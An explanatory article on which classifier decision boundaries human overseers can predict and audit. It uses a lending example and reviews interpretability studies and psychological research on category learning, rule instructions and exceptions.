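# Which AI decision boundaries can human overseers simulate and audit?

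## What does it mean to simulate or audit a decision boundary?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. For example, a spam filter sorts emails into junk and non-junk, and a lender's credit model sorts loan applicants into approved and rejected. The facts the program uses about each case are called features. Each possible case can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the line or surface between regions assigned to different classes.

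Human oversight of a classifier often relies on the overseer to predict which side of the decision boundary a case will fall on, and to notice if the boundary is in the wrong place. Someone who understood the model perfectly would have a good start on both tasks. Most people understand most models only in part, so they may be able to do one without the other.

### One loan, five boundaries

Suppose a lender looks at only two features, yearly income and existing debt. On a sheet of paper with income along the bottom and debt up the side, each applicant is a dot, and the lender's model marks part of the sheet "approve" and the rest "reject". Here are five ways of dividing the sheet:

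1. A single-feature rule: reject if income is below 20,000, otherwise approve. The boundary is one vertical line, and debt makes no difference.
2. A conjunction: approve if income is at least 20,000 and debt is below 10,000. The approved region is the bottom right corner.
3. An exclusive-or rule: approve if exactly one of two conditions holds, an income of at least 20,000 or a debt of at least 10,000. The approved regions sit in opposite corners.
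4. A weighted sum: take the income, subtract twice the debt, and approve if the result is at least 10,000. The boundary is a slanted line, so extra income can make up for extra debt.
5. A rule with exceptions: approve if income is at least 20,000, except for anyone who earns between 40,000 and 45,000 and owes less than 2,000. The boundary is the vertical line again, plus a small rectangle on the bottom edge.

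No sensible lender would write the third or the fifth, but a learning algorithm could produce either, for instance because a few borrowers inside that rectangle happened to default in the training data.

| Income and debt | Single-feature rule | Conjunction | Exclusive-or rule | Weighted sum | Rule with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 and 5,000 | approve | approve | approve | approve | approve |
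| 30,000 and 15,000 | approve | reject | reject | reject | approve |
| 15,000 and 15,000 | reject | reject | approve | reject | reject |
| 15,000 and 5,000 | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 42,000 and 1,000 | approve | approve | approve | approve | reject |

The conjunction and the weighted sum give the same result for all five applicants, but different results for someone who earns 60,000 and owes 20,000. The weighted sum approves this applicant (60,000 minus 40,000 leaves 20,000), while the conjunction rejects them. A person who mistook one model for the other could go a long time without finding out.

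### Simulatability

Simulatability is how well a person can work out a model's output for a given input. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offered a definition that later experimenters took up. It calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". Lipton then restated this in a more testable form, in which a person uses the input and the model's parameters to step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time.

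Contemplating a whole model can take much more work than stepping through one prediction. A decision tree, for example, sends each case down a chain of questions until it reaches an answer. A full tree that asks every applicant ten yes-or-no questions contains 1,023 questions in total, but following one applicant means answering only ten. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) measures the second by counting operations. In its example tree, one input reaches its answer after five branches and 17 elementary operations, while another takes ten branches and 32 operations. In a weighted sum, by contrast, every weight enters every calculation, so the work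 per prediction grows with the size of the model.

Lipton conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thought human capacity so limited that the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. If that is right, every family of models has members that nobody can simulate. A weighted sum over thousands of features, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. This casts doubt on the practice of calling whole families "interpretable by construction", meaning understandable because of their form alone. However, the argument rests on general human limits and does not establish where the limit lies for any particular family.

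The difference between one case and the whole model can also be defined mathematically. Under the conjunction above, the model rejects an applicant with an income of 15,000 whatever their debt. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set of features like this a local sufficient reason, because fixing those features fixes the output. A global sufficient reason has to do the same for every possible applicant, so for the conjunction it must include both income and debt. They proved that for weighted sums, a computer can find the smallest local sufficient reason in polynomial time (roughly, without the work exploding as features are added). The global version of the problem is coNP-complete, so almost certainly no polynomial-time method exists for it. For decision trees, the global problem is the tractable one. These are worst-case results about computers,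 so they don't settle which question a person would find easier, but they undercut the assumption that a model which is easy to explain one decision at a time must be easy to explain as a whole.

### The tasks

To measure simulatability, experimenters need a task that participants can get right or wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described two such tasks in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

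In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation of the model, and must give the model's output "regardless of the true output". For example, if the model rejects a loan applicant who would have repaid, the correct response is "reject".

In counterfactual simulation, the person also learns the model's output and has to say what would change it. The conjunction rejects the applicant in the second row of the table, who earns 30,000 and owes 15,000, but would approve them if their debt fell below 10,000. Under the weighted sum, the applicant could get approved by cutting the debt to 10,000 or raising their income to 40,000. Under the exclusive-or rule, they could even get approved by earning less than 20,000.

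Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a different version, in which they edited the input themselves and asked participants to predict the new output. This is easier to run at scale than asking participants to invent changes. The two versions share a name but probably measure rather different things. When there are only two possible outputs, participants can get about half of the edited cases right by guessing, but they need some idea of where the boundary is to find a change that alters the output.

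A third task is verification. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, showed people a set of rules, some facts about a fictional alien and a recommended meal or medicine, and asked whether the recommendation fitted the rules. The loan equivalent is a clerk checking a rejection letter against the lending policy. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence attorney who wants to confirm that a client's risk score follows from the model. When a model has only two outputs, verification is little more than forward simulation in which the person is also shown a proposed answer.

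In all of these tasks, answers are judged against the model itself. An auditor looks for cases or regions where the model decides wrongly or for a bad reason, and so needs an outside standard, such as who actually repaid or what the law allows a lender to consider. The auditor also has to fix that standard in advance. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that any imperfect classifier looks unfair to the group consisting of exactly the people it got wrong.

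### Predicting every case and missing the error

Suppose a loan officer working with the rule with exceptions knows its main part, approve from 20,000 upwards, but not the exception. If applicants are spread evenly over incomes up to 100,000 and debts up to 50,000, the small rectangle contains one applicant in 500, so the officer's predictions are right 99.8% of the time. A test with 40 random applicants would miss the rectangle about 92% of the time, and the officer would get a perfect score even though the lender is rejecting people with decent incomes and very little debt.

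More practice at prediction might eventually expose that error, but it would not help an officer who computes the weighted sum correctly and already predicts the model's decision on every applicant. Suppose the repayment records show that debt should count one and a half times instead of twice. Then the model wrongly rejects everyone in a wedge between two slanted lines, including an applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 18,000, and the wedge widens as debt increases. The officer cannot find this error from the subtraction and would have to compare decisions with outcomes across a whole region of the sheet.

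Looking at many cases isn't always enough either, if the auditor groups them the wrong way. If applicants are spread evenly across the four corners of the exclusive-or rule, the model approves half of the applicants at each income level and half at each debt level. An auditor who checks approval rates by income, and then by debt, finds no difference. Yet the model approves every low earner with large debts and rejects every low earner with small ones. Kearns and colleagues show the same problem with race and gender, using a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. Each race and each gender has a 50% acceptance rate, but the rate for black women is zero.

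Auditors can address this by checking combinations of attributes, but the number of combinations doubles with every extra yes-or-no attribute. Kearns and colleagues proved that this kind of audit is computationally hard in the worst case, even when the groups are simple conjunctions of attributes. They did find that fast off-the-shelf regression methods worked well in searching for mistreated groups on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes. Software is better suited to this search than a person reading files one by one.

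Counterfactuals have a related weakness. An applicant who hears "you would have got the loan with a debt of 9,000" will naturally assume that 8,900 would have done as well. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) compares two models consistent with the same statement of this kind. For a shallow decision tree the assumption holds, since the whole neighbourhood of the counterfactual gets the same label. For a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, the prediction can flip back after a tiny step, so the statement gives the label of only a single point. An auditor can extrapolate from a counterfactual only if they already know that the boundary is simple, which is a large part of what they are trying to find out.

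Some experimenters acknowledge that a good prediction score establishes little. Slack and colleagues treat their simulation tasks as a lower bound: a model that people fail to simulate should not count as interpretable, but success does not show that it is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) lists as a limitation that forward simulation captures only what a participant can predict, which is one component of understanding.

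### Learning, reading and recalling

A prediction score also depends on how the person learned about the boundary. A new loan officer might read old files, each stamped with its decision, and try to infer the policy. This is learning from labelled examples, the usual set-up in psychological research on categories, where some ways of combining features are much harder to learn than others. Hase and Bansal's participants began this way, studying 16 examples with the model's predictions attached and then predicting new cases without looking back at the examples.

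The officer might instead have the policy on the desk. Lage and colleagues tested this situation. They kept the rules in view throughout and asked about a different alien in each question, which discouraged participants from carrying anything over. A good score here shows that people can follow rules in front of them, but not that they could recall those rules an hour later without looking at them.

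People can be much less accurate at predicting a model's decisions when they have to recall an explanation than when they can read it. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict a neural network's decisions about wines or mushrooms, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The explanations were surrogate models, which are simple models fitted to imitate the network, and they matched it on 90% of the test cases. Among participants who received a small decision tree, accuracy on mushrooms was 78.7% with the tree in view and 63.9% with it hidden. On wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%.

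Participants who received weights showed no significant drop, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to internalise. That may be true for the wine task, but on the mushroom task participants scored only 65.6% even with the weights in front of them, so they had not learned much that they could forget.

In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) asked 160 people to estimate a model's house price predictions before and after seeing an explanation of each case, and later to type out the explanation's weights from memory. When the explanation used a single set of weights for all houses, the average error was about $145,000 with the explanation in view and $270,000 without it, for houses that cost about $590,000 on average. Memory doesn't account for all of that difference, because the visible explanation included its own worked-out estimate, which spared people the arithmetic.

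Both experiments also mix recall of the explanation with learning from examples. Participants saw the model's actual answer after each prediction, so someone who had forgotten the explanation could still learn roughly where the boundary was from the cases. Many overseers probably rely on both. A reviewer with the rule on screen can read it, but one who has to notice a questionable decision in a long queue relies on a half-remembered policy and a few hundred past cases.

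## Which boundaries do people learn from examples, and which defeat them?

Some policies are much harder than others for a reviewer to learn from past cases. Psychologists have studied why since at least 1961, when Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked people to sort eight objects into two groups. Each object was a square or a triangle, black or white, and large or small. Four belonged to group A and four to group B. Participants saw one object at a time, guessed its group and then found out whether they were right.

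Eight objects can form two groups of four in 70 ways, but these make only six types of problem, because many are the same problem with the features exchanged. Putting all the squares in group A, for instance, has the same structure as putting all the black objects there.

| Type | Members of group A | A rule for group A |
|---|---|---|
| I | all four squares | square |
| II | both black squares, both white triangles | exactly one of: square, white |
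| III | both black squares, large white square, small black triangle | if large, it must be square; if small, it must be black |
| IV | both black squares, large white square, large black triangle | at least two of: square, black, large |
| V | both black squares, large white square, small white triangle | square, but the small white square and small white triangle swap groups |
| VI | large black square, small white square, small black triangle, large white triangle | an odd number of: square, black, large |

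Type I is a single-feature rule and Type II is an exclusive-or rule. Type IV is a weighted sum with equal weights. An object scores one point each for being square, black and large, and needs two points to enter group A. A learner can also treat Types III, IV and V as a rule with exceptions, where group A contains the squares, except that one of the triangles replaces the small white square. These three types account for 56 of the 70 groupings, so most groupings are rules with exceptions. Conjunctions of two features aren't in the list because they pick out only two of the eight objects.

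### How long each type takes

The original study had only six participants. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated it with 120 students in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (1994). Their shapes had solid or dotted lines inside instead of being black or white. Each student learned two of the six types, so 40 students learned each type. They continued until they completed four rounds of the eight objects without a mistake or made 400 guesses.

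On average, students needed 44.0 trials for Type I (the single-feature rule), 85.4 for Type II (the exclusive-or rule), 121.6 for Type III, 127.0 for Type IV, 133.8 for Type V and between 190 and 200 for Type VI. These counts include the final faultless run of 32 trials, so students made their last mistake after about a dozen trials on Type I and more than 50 on Type II. The differences between Types III, IV and V were not statistically significant, but all the other steps in the order were.

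Only six of the 240 attempts failed, four of them on Type VI. An undergraduate with enough patience can learn any of these boundaries, but with only eight objects, they can always memorise the answers. Lenders see more than eight kinds of applicant, so the speed of learning probably tells us more about real policies than the high success rate does.

In Type V, one of the rules with exceptions, students made the most errors on the two objects that had swapped groups. They made the fewest on objects that looked most like the rest of their group.

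### Why two features can be easier than one with exceptions

Students learned the exclusive-or rule faster than the rules with exceptions. This is surprising because shape alone classifies six of the eight objects correctly under "Squares, with one swap", whereas no single feature does better than chance under the exclusive-or rule.

Resemblance doesn't help with an exclusive-or rule either. In Type II, the large black square is in group A, and three objects differ from it by one feature. The small black square is also in group A, but the large white square and the large black triangle are in group B. In Type IV, all three are in group A with the large black square. Someone who sorts new objects by their likeness to old ones should therefore find Type IV easier.

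Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins suggested that people learn where to direct their attention, which psychologists call selective attention. Size makes no difference in Type II, so anyone who notices this can ignore it and treat the eight objects as four matching pairs. In Types III, IV and V, every feature matters for at least some objects. Several psychologists have built selective attention into mathematical models. In one of these, ALCOVE, the learner stores every example and compares new objects with the stored ones. Differences on a feature count for more when the learner attends to that feature.

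A simplified version of the calculation shows how this changes the order. Suppose each feature on which two objects differ multiplies their similarity by 0.2. For the large black square in Type II, the similarities to the members of its own group (itself included) are 1, 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008, which add up to 1.248. Its similarities to all eight objects add up to 1.728, so 72% of the total comes from the right group. Now suppose the learner stops attending to size and divides that attention equally between shape and colour. A difference in size then has no effect, and a difference in shape or colour multiplies the similarity by about 0.09. The right group's share rises to 85%.

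| Type | Share pointing to the right group, equal attention | Share with attention placed where it helps most | Mean trials in the 1994 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 83% | 99% | 44.0 |
| II | 72% | 85% | 85.4 |
| III | 78% | 78% | 121.6 |
| IV | 79% | 79% | 127.0 |
| V | 73% | 75% | 133.8 |
| VI | 65% | 65% | 190 to 200 |

The exclusive-or rule is the second hardest of the six with equal attention but the second easiest with well-placed attention, because it gains a lot from ignoring a feature and the rules with exceptions gain almost nothing. This result depends on how sharply similarity falls with each difference. If each difference only halved similarity, Type IV would still be easier than the exclusive-or rule even with the best attention. The full ALCOVE model has free parameters for this, and after fitting them Nosofsky and colleagues accounted for 95.5% of the variation in their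 learning curves, more than with any of the three rival models they tried.

### Where the exclusive-or advantage disappears

If attention is the reason, the advantage should vanish when people can't separate the features. *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996) tested this with 288 students and eight colour patches that varied in hue, brightness and saturation. Most people see such a patch as a single colour and have trouble judging its brightness separately from its hue and saturation.

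The order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, was now I, IV, III, V, II, VI, the same as in the equal-attention column above. When Nosofsky and Palmeri fitted ALCOVE to the results, the best value for the rate at which people shift their attention was zero. They warned against relying too heavily on comparisons between experiments, since students learned all the colour problems more slowly and the colours may have been harder to tell apart. Still, the model had predicted the reversal in advance.

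The advantage can also shrink when features are less tightly bound together than hue and brightness. *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning* (Kurtz, 2005) used squares with a yellow or white border, a smooth or dotted texture and sometimes a diagonal line. These features are easy to point out, but they stand out less than shape and size. Students gave 71% correct answers while learning the exclusive-or rule, 72% while learning the two-out-of-three rule of Type IV and 95% while learning the single-feature rule. More of the exclusive-or group than the Type IV group reached a perfect run within the 72 trials allowed (44% against 26%), but with groups of this size the difference could easily be chance.

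Selective attention doesn't explain another of Kurtz's results well. After the sorting task, students rated how similar pairs of squares looked. Those who had learned the exclusive-or rule should have given extra weight to its two relevant features, but a match on the irrelevant feature predicted their ratings about as well as a match on either relevant one. Kurtz concluded that learners were recoding the objects somehow, for instance by treating the two relevant features as a pair. A match on that pair predicted the ratings better than a match on any single feature.

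Even with objects that are easy to analyse, the advantage is less certain than textbooks long assumed. In 2013 Kurtz, Levering and colleagues reviewed the literature and ran new experiments. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, summarise that work as showing that people learn the exclusive-or rule no faster than Types III, IV and V unless the instructions encourage them to look for rules or attend to particular features. Some participants learned it very quickly and others very slowly, so a group's average depends largely on how many of each it contains.

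Between problems, the students in the 1994 experiment heard that the "relevant rule and dimensions" would be new. This could have encouraged them to look for rules, although they already showed the exclusive-or advantage on the first problem. Children and monkeys showed no such advantage in two studies that Pape and colleagues cite. Four rhesus monkeys found the exclusive-or rule harder than Types III to V, and children aged three, five and eight found it the hardest of Types I to IV.

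The single-feature rule was the easiest to learn in all of these experiments, and Type VI was usually the hardest where it was included. The exclusive-or rule's ranking varied between experiments. A lender who wants to know whether staff could learn an exclusive-or rule from old files would have to check how clearly the files set out the two features and whether anyone has told the staff to look for a rule.

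### Is a hard boundary just one with a long description?

Selective attention explains the difficulty of learning a category by what the learner does, but Feldman proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) that the difficulty lies in the category itself. A category's Boolean complexity is the length of the shortest formula that picks out exactly its members using only "and", "or" and "not". A formula's length is the number of times features appear in it.

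Any of the six types can be written out as a list of four objects with three features each, which makes 12 mentions. For Type I, the list shrinks to "square", with one mention. For Type II, it shrinks to "square and black, or triangle and white", with four. Type VI hardly shrinks at all:

- square and (black and large, or white and small), or
- triangle and (black and small, or white and large).

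That makes ten mentions. Feldman's formulas for Types III, IV and V each had six, so the counts for Types I to VI were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. This matches the order in which people learned the types.

Feldman then tested 41 types of category with three or four features. Participants studied drawings of amoebas, with members of the category in the top half of the screen and the rest in the bottom half. They then sorted the same amoebas from memory. Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose, and it was higher when the smaller group was labelled as the category. Together, these factors explained about half the variation in accuracy between categories.

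The label affects how easily people learn a boundary, even though it doesn't change the boundary. "Approve if income is high and debt is low" and "reject if income is low or debt is high" are the same policy. Older experiments had found that people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules, and Feldman argued that this reflected a preference for naming the smaller group. If this preference carries over to lending, staff would learn a policy more easily when it describes the rarer decision.

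Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, shortened the formulas for the six types more thoroughly and found that some of Feldman's values were too high. With the corrected values, Boolean complexity no longer predicts the order of difficulty. For example, the Type III rule, "square and large, or black and small", takes four mentions, the same as the exclusive-or rule, but the students in the 1994 experiment needed 36 more trials to learn Type III.

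The two formulas correspond to decision trees of the same size. For the exclusive-or rule, you ask about shape and then, whatever the answer, about colour. For Type III, you ask about size and then about either shape or colour. Each tree has three questions, and classifying any one object takes two of them. But the Type III tree uses all three features, so a learner can't ignore any of them. Counting questions, a natural way to measure a tree, wouldn't show this difference. The extra feature might matter less to someone with the tree printed in front of them, who doesn't need to discover which features to look at.

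Boolean complexity also depends on the choice of "and", "or" and "not" as building blocks. If "an odd number of" were also a building block, Type VI would need only three mentions and should be easier to learn than Type III. But Type VI was the hardest type, so people learning from examples don't seem to look for rules of that kind.

Pape and colleagues found a measure that fits both the classic order and the reversed one. It is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about an object's group after a person learns some of its features. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Under the exclusive-or rule, learning any single feature leaves a full bit. Learning shape and colour together leaves no uncertainty, while shape and size together still leave a full bit. The auditor in the lending example found nothing wrong for the same reason, having checked approval rates by income and then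 by debt, but not by both together.

Pape and colleagues calculated a total for each type by adding up the uncertainty that remains after the learner sees zero, one, two and three features. If the learner always picks the most informative features, the exclusive-or rule totals 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 bits. Types III, IV and V total 2.31 bits each, so the exclusive-or rule should be easier. If the learner gets an average pair of features instead of the best pair, the exclusive-or rule's total rises to 2.67 bits. Types III, IV and V then total between 2.31 and 2.60, so the exclusive-or rule should be harder than all three.

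This suggests why some people learn fast and others slowly. Pape and colleagues speculate that slow learners build rules around one feature at a time, which doesn't work for an exclusive-or rule, while fast learners consider two together. Nobody observed participants doing this in these studies, but it would explain why telling people to look for rules makes such a difference.

### Do additive rules come naturally?

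Weighted sums are often considered easy to understand, perhaps because weighing pros against cons is so familiar. Prototype theory, a similar idea in psychology, holds that people form an average member of each category and assign a new object to the category whose average it resembles most. With features like shape and colour, this amounts to adding up the evidence from each feature separately.

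Two categories are linearly separable if comparing some weighted sum of an object's features with a threshold puts every object in the right category. Of the six types, only I and IV are linearly separable. The exclusive-or rule isn't, because being white would have to count towards a category for a triangle and against it for a square, and a single weight can't do both. If people sort objects by adding up evidence, they should find linearly separable categories easier to learn.

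Comparing Type II with Type IV isn't a fair test of this, because Type II depends on two features and Type IV on three. Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) ran a better-controlled comparison and found no significant difference, but the most cited version had only 16 people per group, most of whom never mastered the task. *Revisiting the linear separability constraint* (Levering, Conaway and Kurtz, 2020) repeated it with 270 students and more training.

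Each group in their experiment had three members. Of the students, 144 learned groups defined by a two-out-of-three rule. In terms of the objects above, group A contained the small black square, the large white square and the large black triangle, each of which has two of the features square, black and large. Each member of group B had just one of them. The other 126 students learned groups that no weighted sum can separate. Small objects were in A and large ones in B, except that the two black triangles swapped places. Levering and colleagues matched the two problems on the average number of features that objects shared within and between groups.

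The students who could have used a weighted sum did worse. They answered correctly 74.5% of the time in training, compared with 80.6% for the students with the inseparable groups. In a final test without feedback, they scored 83.8% and the other students scored 92.3%.

The final test also included two objects that the students had not seen in training: the large black square, which has all three of group A's typical features, and its opposite, the small white triangle. Students trained on the additive two-out-of-three rule put these objects in the expected group only 53.7% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The same was true of the 67 students who made no mistakes on the six familiar objects. Those 67 had not learned the additive rule, but a test limited to familiar objects would not have shown this.

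This is good evidence that people don't automatically sort things by adding up features. It is weaker evidence that additive rules are hard in general, because a learner who relies on resemblance to remembered examples would have found the inseparable groups easier anyway. Under the two-out-of-three rule, all six pairs of items that differed in only one feature had members in opposite groups. In the inseparable problem, four such pairs had members in opposite groups and two had both members in the same group.

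People learn additive categories more easily when fewer cases are borderline. In a second experiment, Kurtz used objects with five features and left out the members that had only three of the five features typical of their group. Students then learned the additive category more easily than the exclusive-or rule. With three features, six of the eight possible objects are one feature away from the other category. Levering and colleagues list other conditions in which earlier studies found an advantage for linearly separable categories, including more examples per category, more than two categories and features with more than two values.

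These conditions are closer to real lending than six geometric shapes are. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write about 10,000 realistic classification problems, such as telling healthy food from unhealthy food by its sodium, fat and protein. As in real-world datasets, most of the boundaries were close to linear, and a few features largely determined the category. A neural network trained on these problems reproduced several patterns found in human category learning. People may well be suited to additive problems like these, in which one or two strong features largely determine the answer.

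But someone who has seen mainly clear cases can sort other clear cases without knowing the boundary. They may not know how much extra income makes up for a given debt, and that trade-off decides the applications near the line. Each feature of the shapes in these experiments had only two values, so the results don't show how well people learn such a trade-off. Other experiments have used continuous features, including experiments where the best boundary is hard to put into words.

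### Getting people to learn the exceptions

Rules with exceptions, which learning algorithms often produce, are dangerous for oversight because the main rule works so well by itself. In the 1994 experiment, errors were concentrated on the exceptions, but training continued until nearly everyone had mastered them. A more recent experiment gave people a fixed amount of training instead.

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. The eight bugs combined two body patterns, two types of antennae and two wing shapes. The groups followed Type V, so one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Training lasted 240 trials, with feedback after each.

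The 63 people who saw the bugs in a random mixture classified 44% of the exceptions correctly in the first fifth of training, which is worse than guessing. This happens when people have already found the main rule and apply it to everything. In the final test, 44.4% of this group followed the rule and its exceptions, and 30.2% still followed the rule alone. By then, they had seen each exception about 30 times, and feedback had given the correct answer each time.

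The order of training made a large difference. A second group of participants started with only rule-following bugs, then saw more and more exceptions until these made up half of the trials. A third group trained in the reverse order. Everyone saw each bug equally often over the course of training.

| Order of training | Followed the rule and its exceptions in the test | Followed the rule alone |
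|---|---|---|
| Exceptions added gradually | 65.3% | 22.2% |
| Random mixture | 44.4% | 30.2% |
| Exceptions withdrawn gradually | 19.4% | 56.9% |

Rubruck and colleagues also trained small neural networks, each on the same sequence of bugs that one participant had seen. The networks showed the same ordering, with 51.4%, 41.3% and 29.2% following the rule and its exceptions. In the networks, early training on the simple rule compressed the features that seemed irrelevant, making them hard to use later. A gradual increase in exceptions helped undo this. The researchers could test the idea in people only indirectly. They first gave some participants a related task that encouraged a simpler view of the bugs, and those participants benefited more from the gradual increase in exceptions.

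Some of the benefit may simply come from having seen the exceptions recently. People who saw them late in training had just seen many when the test began, while people who saw them early had just finished a block without any and may have forgotten them. The experiment had no delayed test to separate the effect of learning order from the effect of time since the last exception.

Forgetting would be a separate problem for overseers. As exceptions became rarer in the third condition, the share of people who followed only the rule rose from 1.4% in the first block to 36.1% in the fourth, within a single training session. A reviewer who learned a model's exceptions in training could similarly forget them after months of routine applications.

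Exceptions made up a quarter of all trials in the experiment, but real ones can be much rarer. In the lending example, the small rectangle of wrongly rejected applicants contains one applicant in 500, so a loan officer would have to go through about 15,000 files to see 30 of them.

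## Does telling people the boundary help them apply it?

Many of the people who learned to sort bugs never mastered the exceptions, even after seeing each one about 30 times. A lender can skip the examples and tell its staff the policy, but how much this helps depends on whether they can apply the description. A loan officer can immediately apply "reject anyone who earns less than 20,000", whereas "approve people whose income is more impressive than their debt is worrying" might be useless even if it describes a model's boundary quite accurately.

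### Striped discs

Psychologists have studied this difference using discs with light and dark stripes that vary in width and tilt. Each disc can be plotted as a point by stripe width and tilt, as each loan applicant was by income and debt. The experimenter draws a boundary across the plot, and participants sort the discs into groups A and B, usually with feedback after each answer.

In a rule-based category, people can decide about each feature separately and then join the decisions with "and", "or" and "not". The rule can use a single feature, such as "A if the stripes are thick", or a conjunction, such as "A if the stripes are thick and tilted".

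In an information-integration category, the best boundary slants across the sheet, as in "A if the stripes are more thick than tilted". Discs with thick, tilted stripes can fall on either side of this line, so it isn't enough to decide whether the stripes are thick and then whether they are tilted. The learner has to weigh thickness against tilt, and the two have no common unit. Ashby and Valentin (2017), in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*, give reading X-rays as a real example. Learning to spot a tumour takes years, and expert radiologists can only partly describe how they do it.

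A slanted boundary is as simple a shape as an upright one. Experimenters often create the information-integration task by rotating a single-feature task 45 degrees on the sheet, which leaves the distances between the discs unchanged. People still learn the single-feature version much faster, and the gap takes at least a few thousand trials to close.

### The COVIS theory

The best-known explanation is COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), which Ashby and three colleagues proposed in 1998. According to this theory, people have two systems for learning categories, and both learn at the same time.

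The verbal system tests explicit rules. A learner might start with "A if the stripes are tilted", keep it in mind, and check it against the feedback. When the rule fails, the learner has to think of another, switch attention to it, and remember not to go back to the first. This takes working memory, but accuracy can jump once the learner finds the right rule.

The procedural system links regions of the sheet to responses, such as pressing the left key, without testing rules. Each time a response is correct, a burst of the brain chemical dopamine strengthens the connections that produced it. This learning is slow, but it works for boundaries that nobody can put into words. The verbal system stays in control as long as its rules give good results.

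Ashby and Valentin list several experiments that support this division. Delaying feedback by as little as 2.5 seconds made information-integration categories harder to learn, while a ten-second delay made no difference to rule-based ones. Swapping the response keys after training disrupted performance only on information-integration categories. A second task that occupied working memory impaired rule-based learning more than information-integration learning.

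A credit model gives its decision at once, but a borrower may take years to repay or default. If the finding on delays holds outside the laboratory, a loan officer could learn to predict the model's decisions intuitively, but would have little chance of learning to sense when they are wrong. This is a large extrapolation from experiments with delays of a few seconds, and critics dispute what those experiments show about learning systems.

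COVIS also predicts that telling people a rule should help the verbal system, because they no longer have to search for the rule, but not the procedural system, which doesn't use rules.

### An experiment with and without instructions

*When instructions don't help* (Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby, 2021) tested this prediction with 58 students. Twenty-seven learned a conjunction and 31 learned an information-integration category, and about half of each group received instructions. The instructions were to answer A "if the lines are thick and tilted" for the conjunction, or "if the lines are more thick than tilted" for the information-integration category, and B otherwise. The instructed students also saw a half-second reminder of the rule after every mistake. The others were told only that they would learn by trial and error.

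Each student sorted 600 discs, in 12 blocks of 50. Rosedahl and colleagues then fitted several kinds of boundary to each student's answers and recorded which kind fitted best. The last two columns of the table give the number of students for whom the best-fitting boundary was the right kind for their task.

| Task | Instructed? | Students | Accuracy in the last 50 trials | Right kind of boundary, first 100 trials | Right kind of boundary, last 100 trials |
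|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | yes | 14 | 81.6% | 8 | 13 |
| Conjunction | no | 13 | 65.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Information-integration | yes | 15 | 79.9% | 7 | 12 |
| Information-integration | no | 16 | 80.0% | 7 | 14 |

Instruction raised final accuracy by more than 16 percentage points for the conjunction. It made no visible difference for the information-integration category in final accuracy, the number of trials students took to reach a good score, or the kind of boundary they used.

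The first result is much more secure than the second. Rosedahl and colleagues planned to test 104 students, but the pandemic cut the experiment short. The final scores on the conjunction were 187 times as likely if instruction made a difference as if it made none. On the information-integration category, the scores were only about four times as likely if instruction made no difference as if it made one, and the data don't rule out a moderate benefit.

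Even the instructed conjunction group made mistakes on nearly a fifth of the last 50 discs. The instruction didn't include the thresholds, so students had to learn from feedback how thick counted as "thick" and how tilted counted as "tilted". They also had to judge thickness and tilt by eye. A loan officer with a printed policy doesn't have to learn the thresholds from feedback or judge the measurements by eye.

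The uninstructed students' trouble with the conjunction is more surprising, since "thick and tilted" is a simple idea. Rosedahl and colleagues think it doesn't occur to people. They cite a 1996 experiment by Alfonso-Reese, in which participants sorted 100 lines of varying length and tilt into two groups however they liked, five times, using a new method each time. Almost all of the hundreds of sortings used one feature, and almost none used a conjunction. More people based their answer on how a line compared with the previous one than on a conjunction.

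### Predicting a boundary without being able to state it

Without instruction, students did better on the information-integration category (80.0%), whose boundary is hard to describe, than on the conjunction (65.1%), which can be described in three words.

The design may explain part of this result. The two groups of discs were 10 units apart in the information-integration task but only 4 in the conjunction task. Rosedahl and colleagues reply that the narrow gap wasn't too hard to see, since instructed students coped with it and instruction doesn't improve eyesight. But a narrow gap could also make the feedback more confusing for someone still looking for the rule, so it would be rash to conclude that slanted boundaries are generally easier to pick up than conjunctions.

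A person can predict a classifier's output fairly well without being able to say where its boundary is. A loan officer who has learned a weighted sum by seeing hundreds of decisions may do well at forward simulation, and may even feel uneasy when the model makes a strange decision. But they can't check whether the model gives debt the right weight, because they don't know what weight it gives.

Overseers who have only practised answering "approve" or "reject" could also struggle with counterfactual simulation, such as saying how much debt an applicant would need to pay off to be approved. Ashby and Valentin cite experiments in which people could easily put rule-based knowledge to new uses, while information-integration knowledge stayed tied to the responses they had practised.

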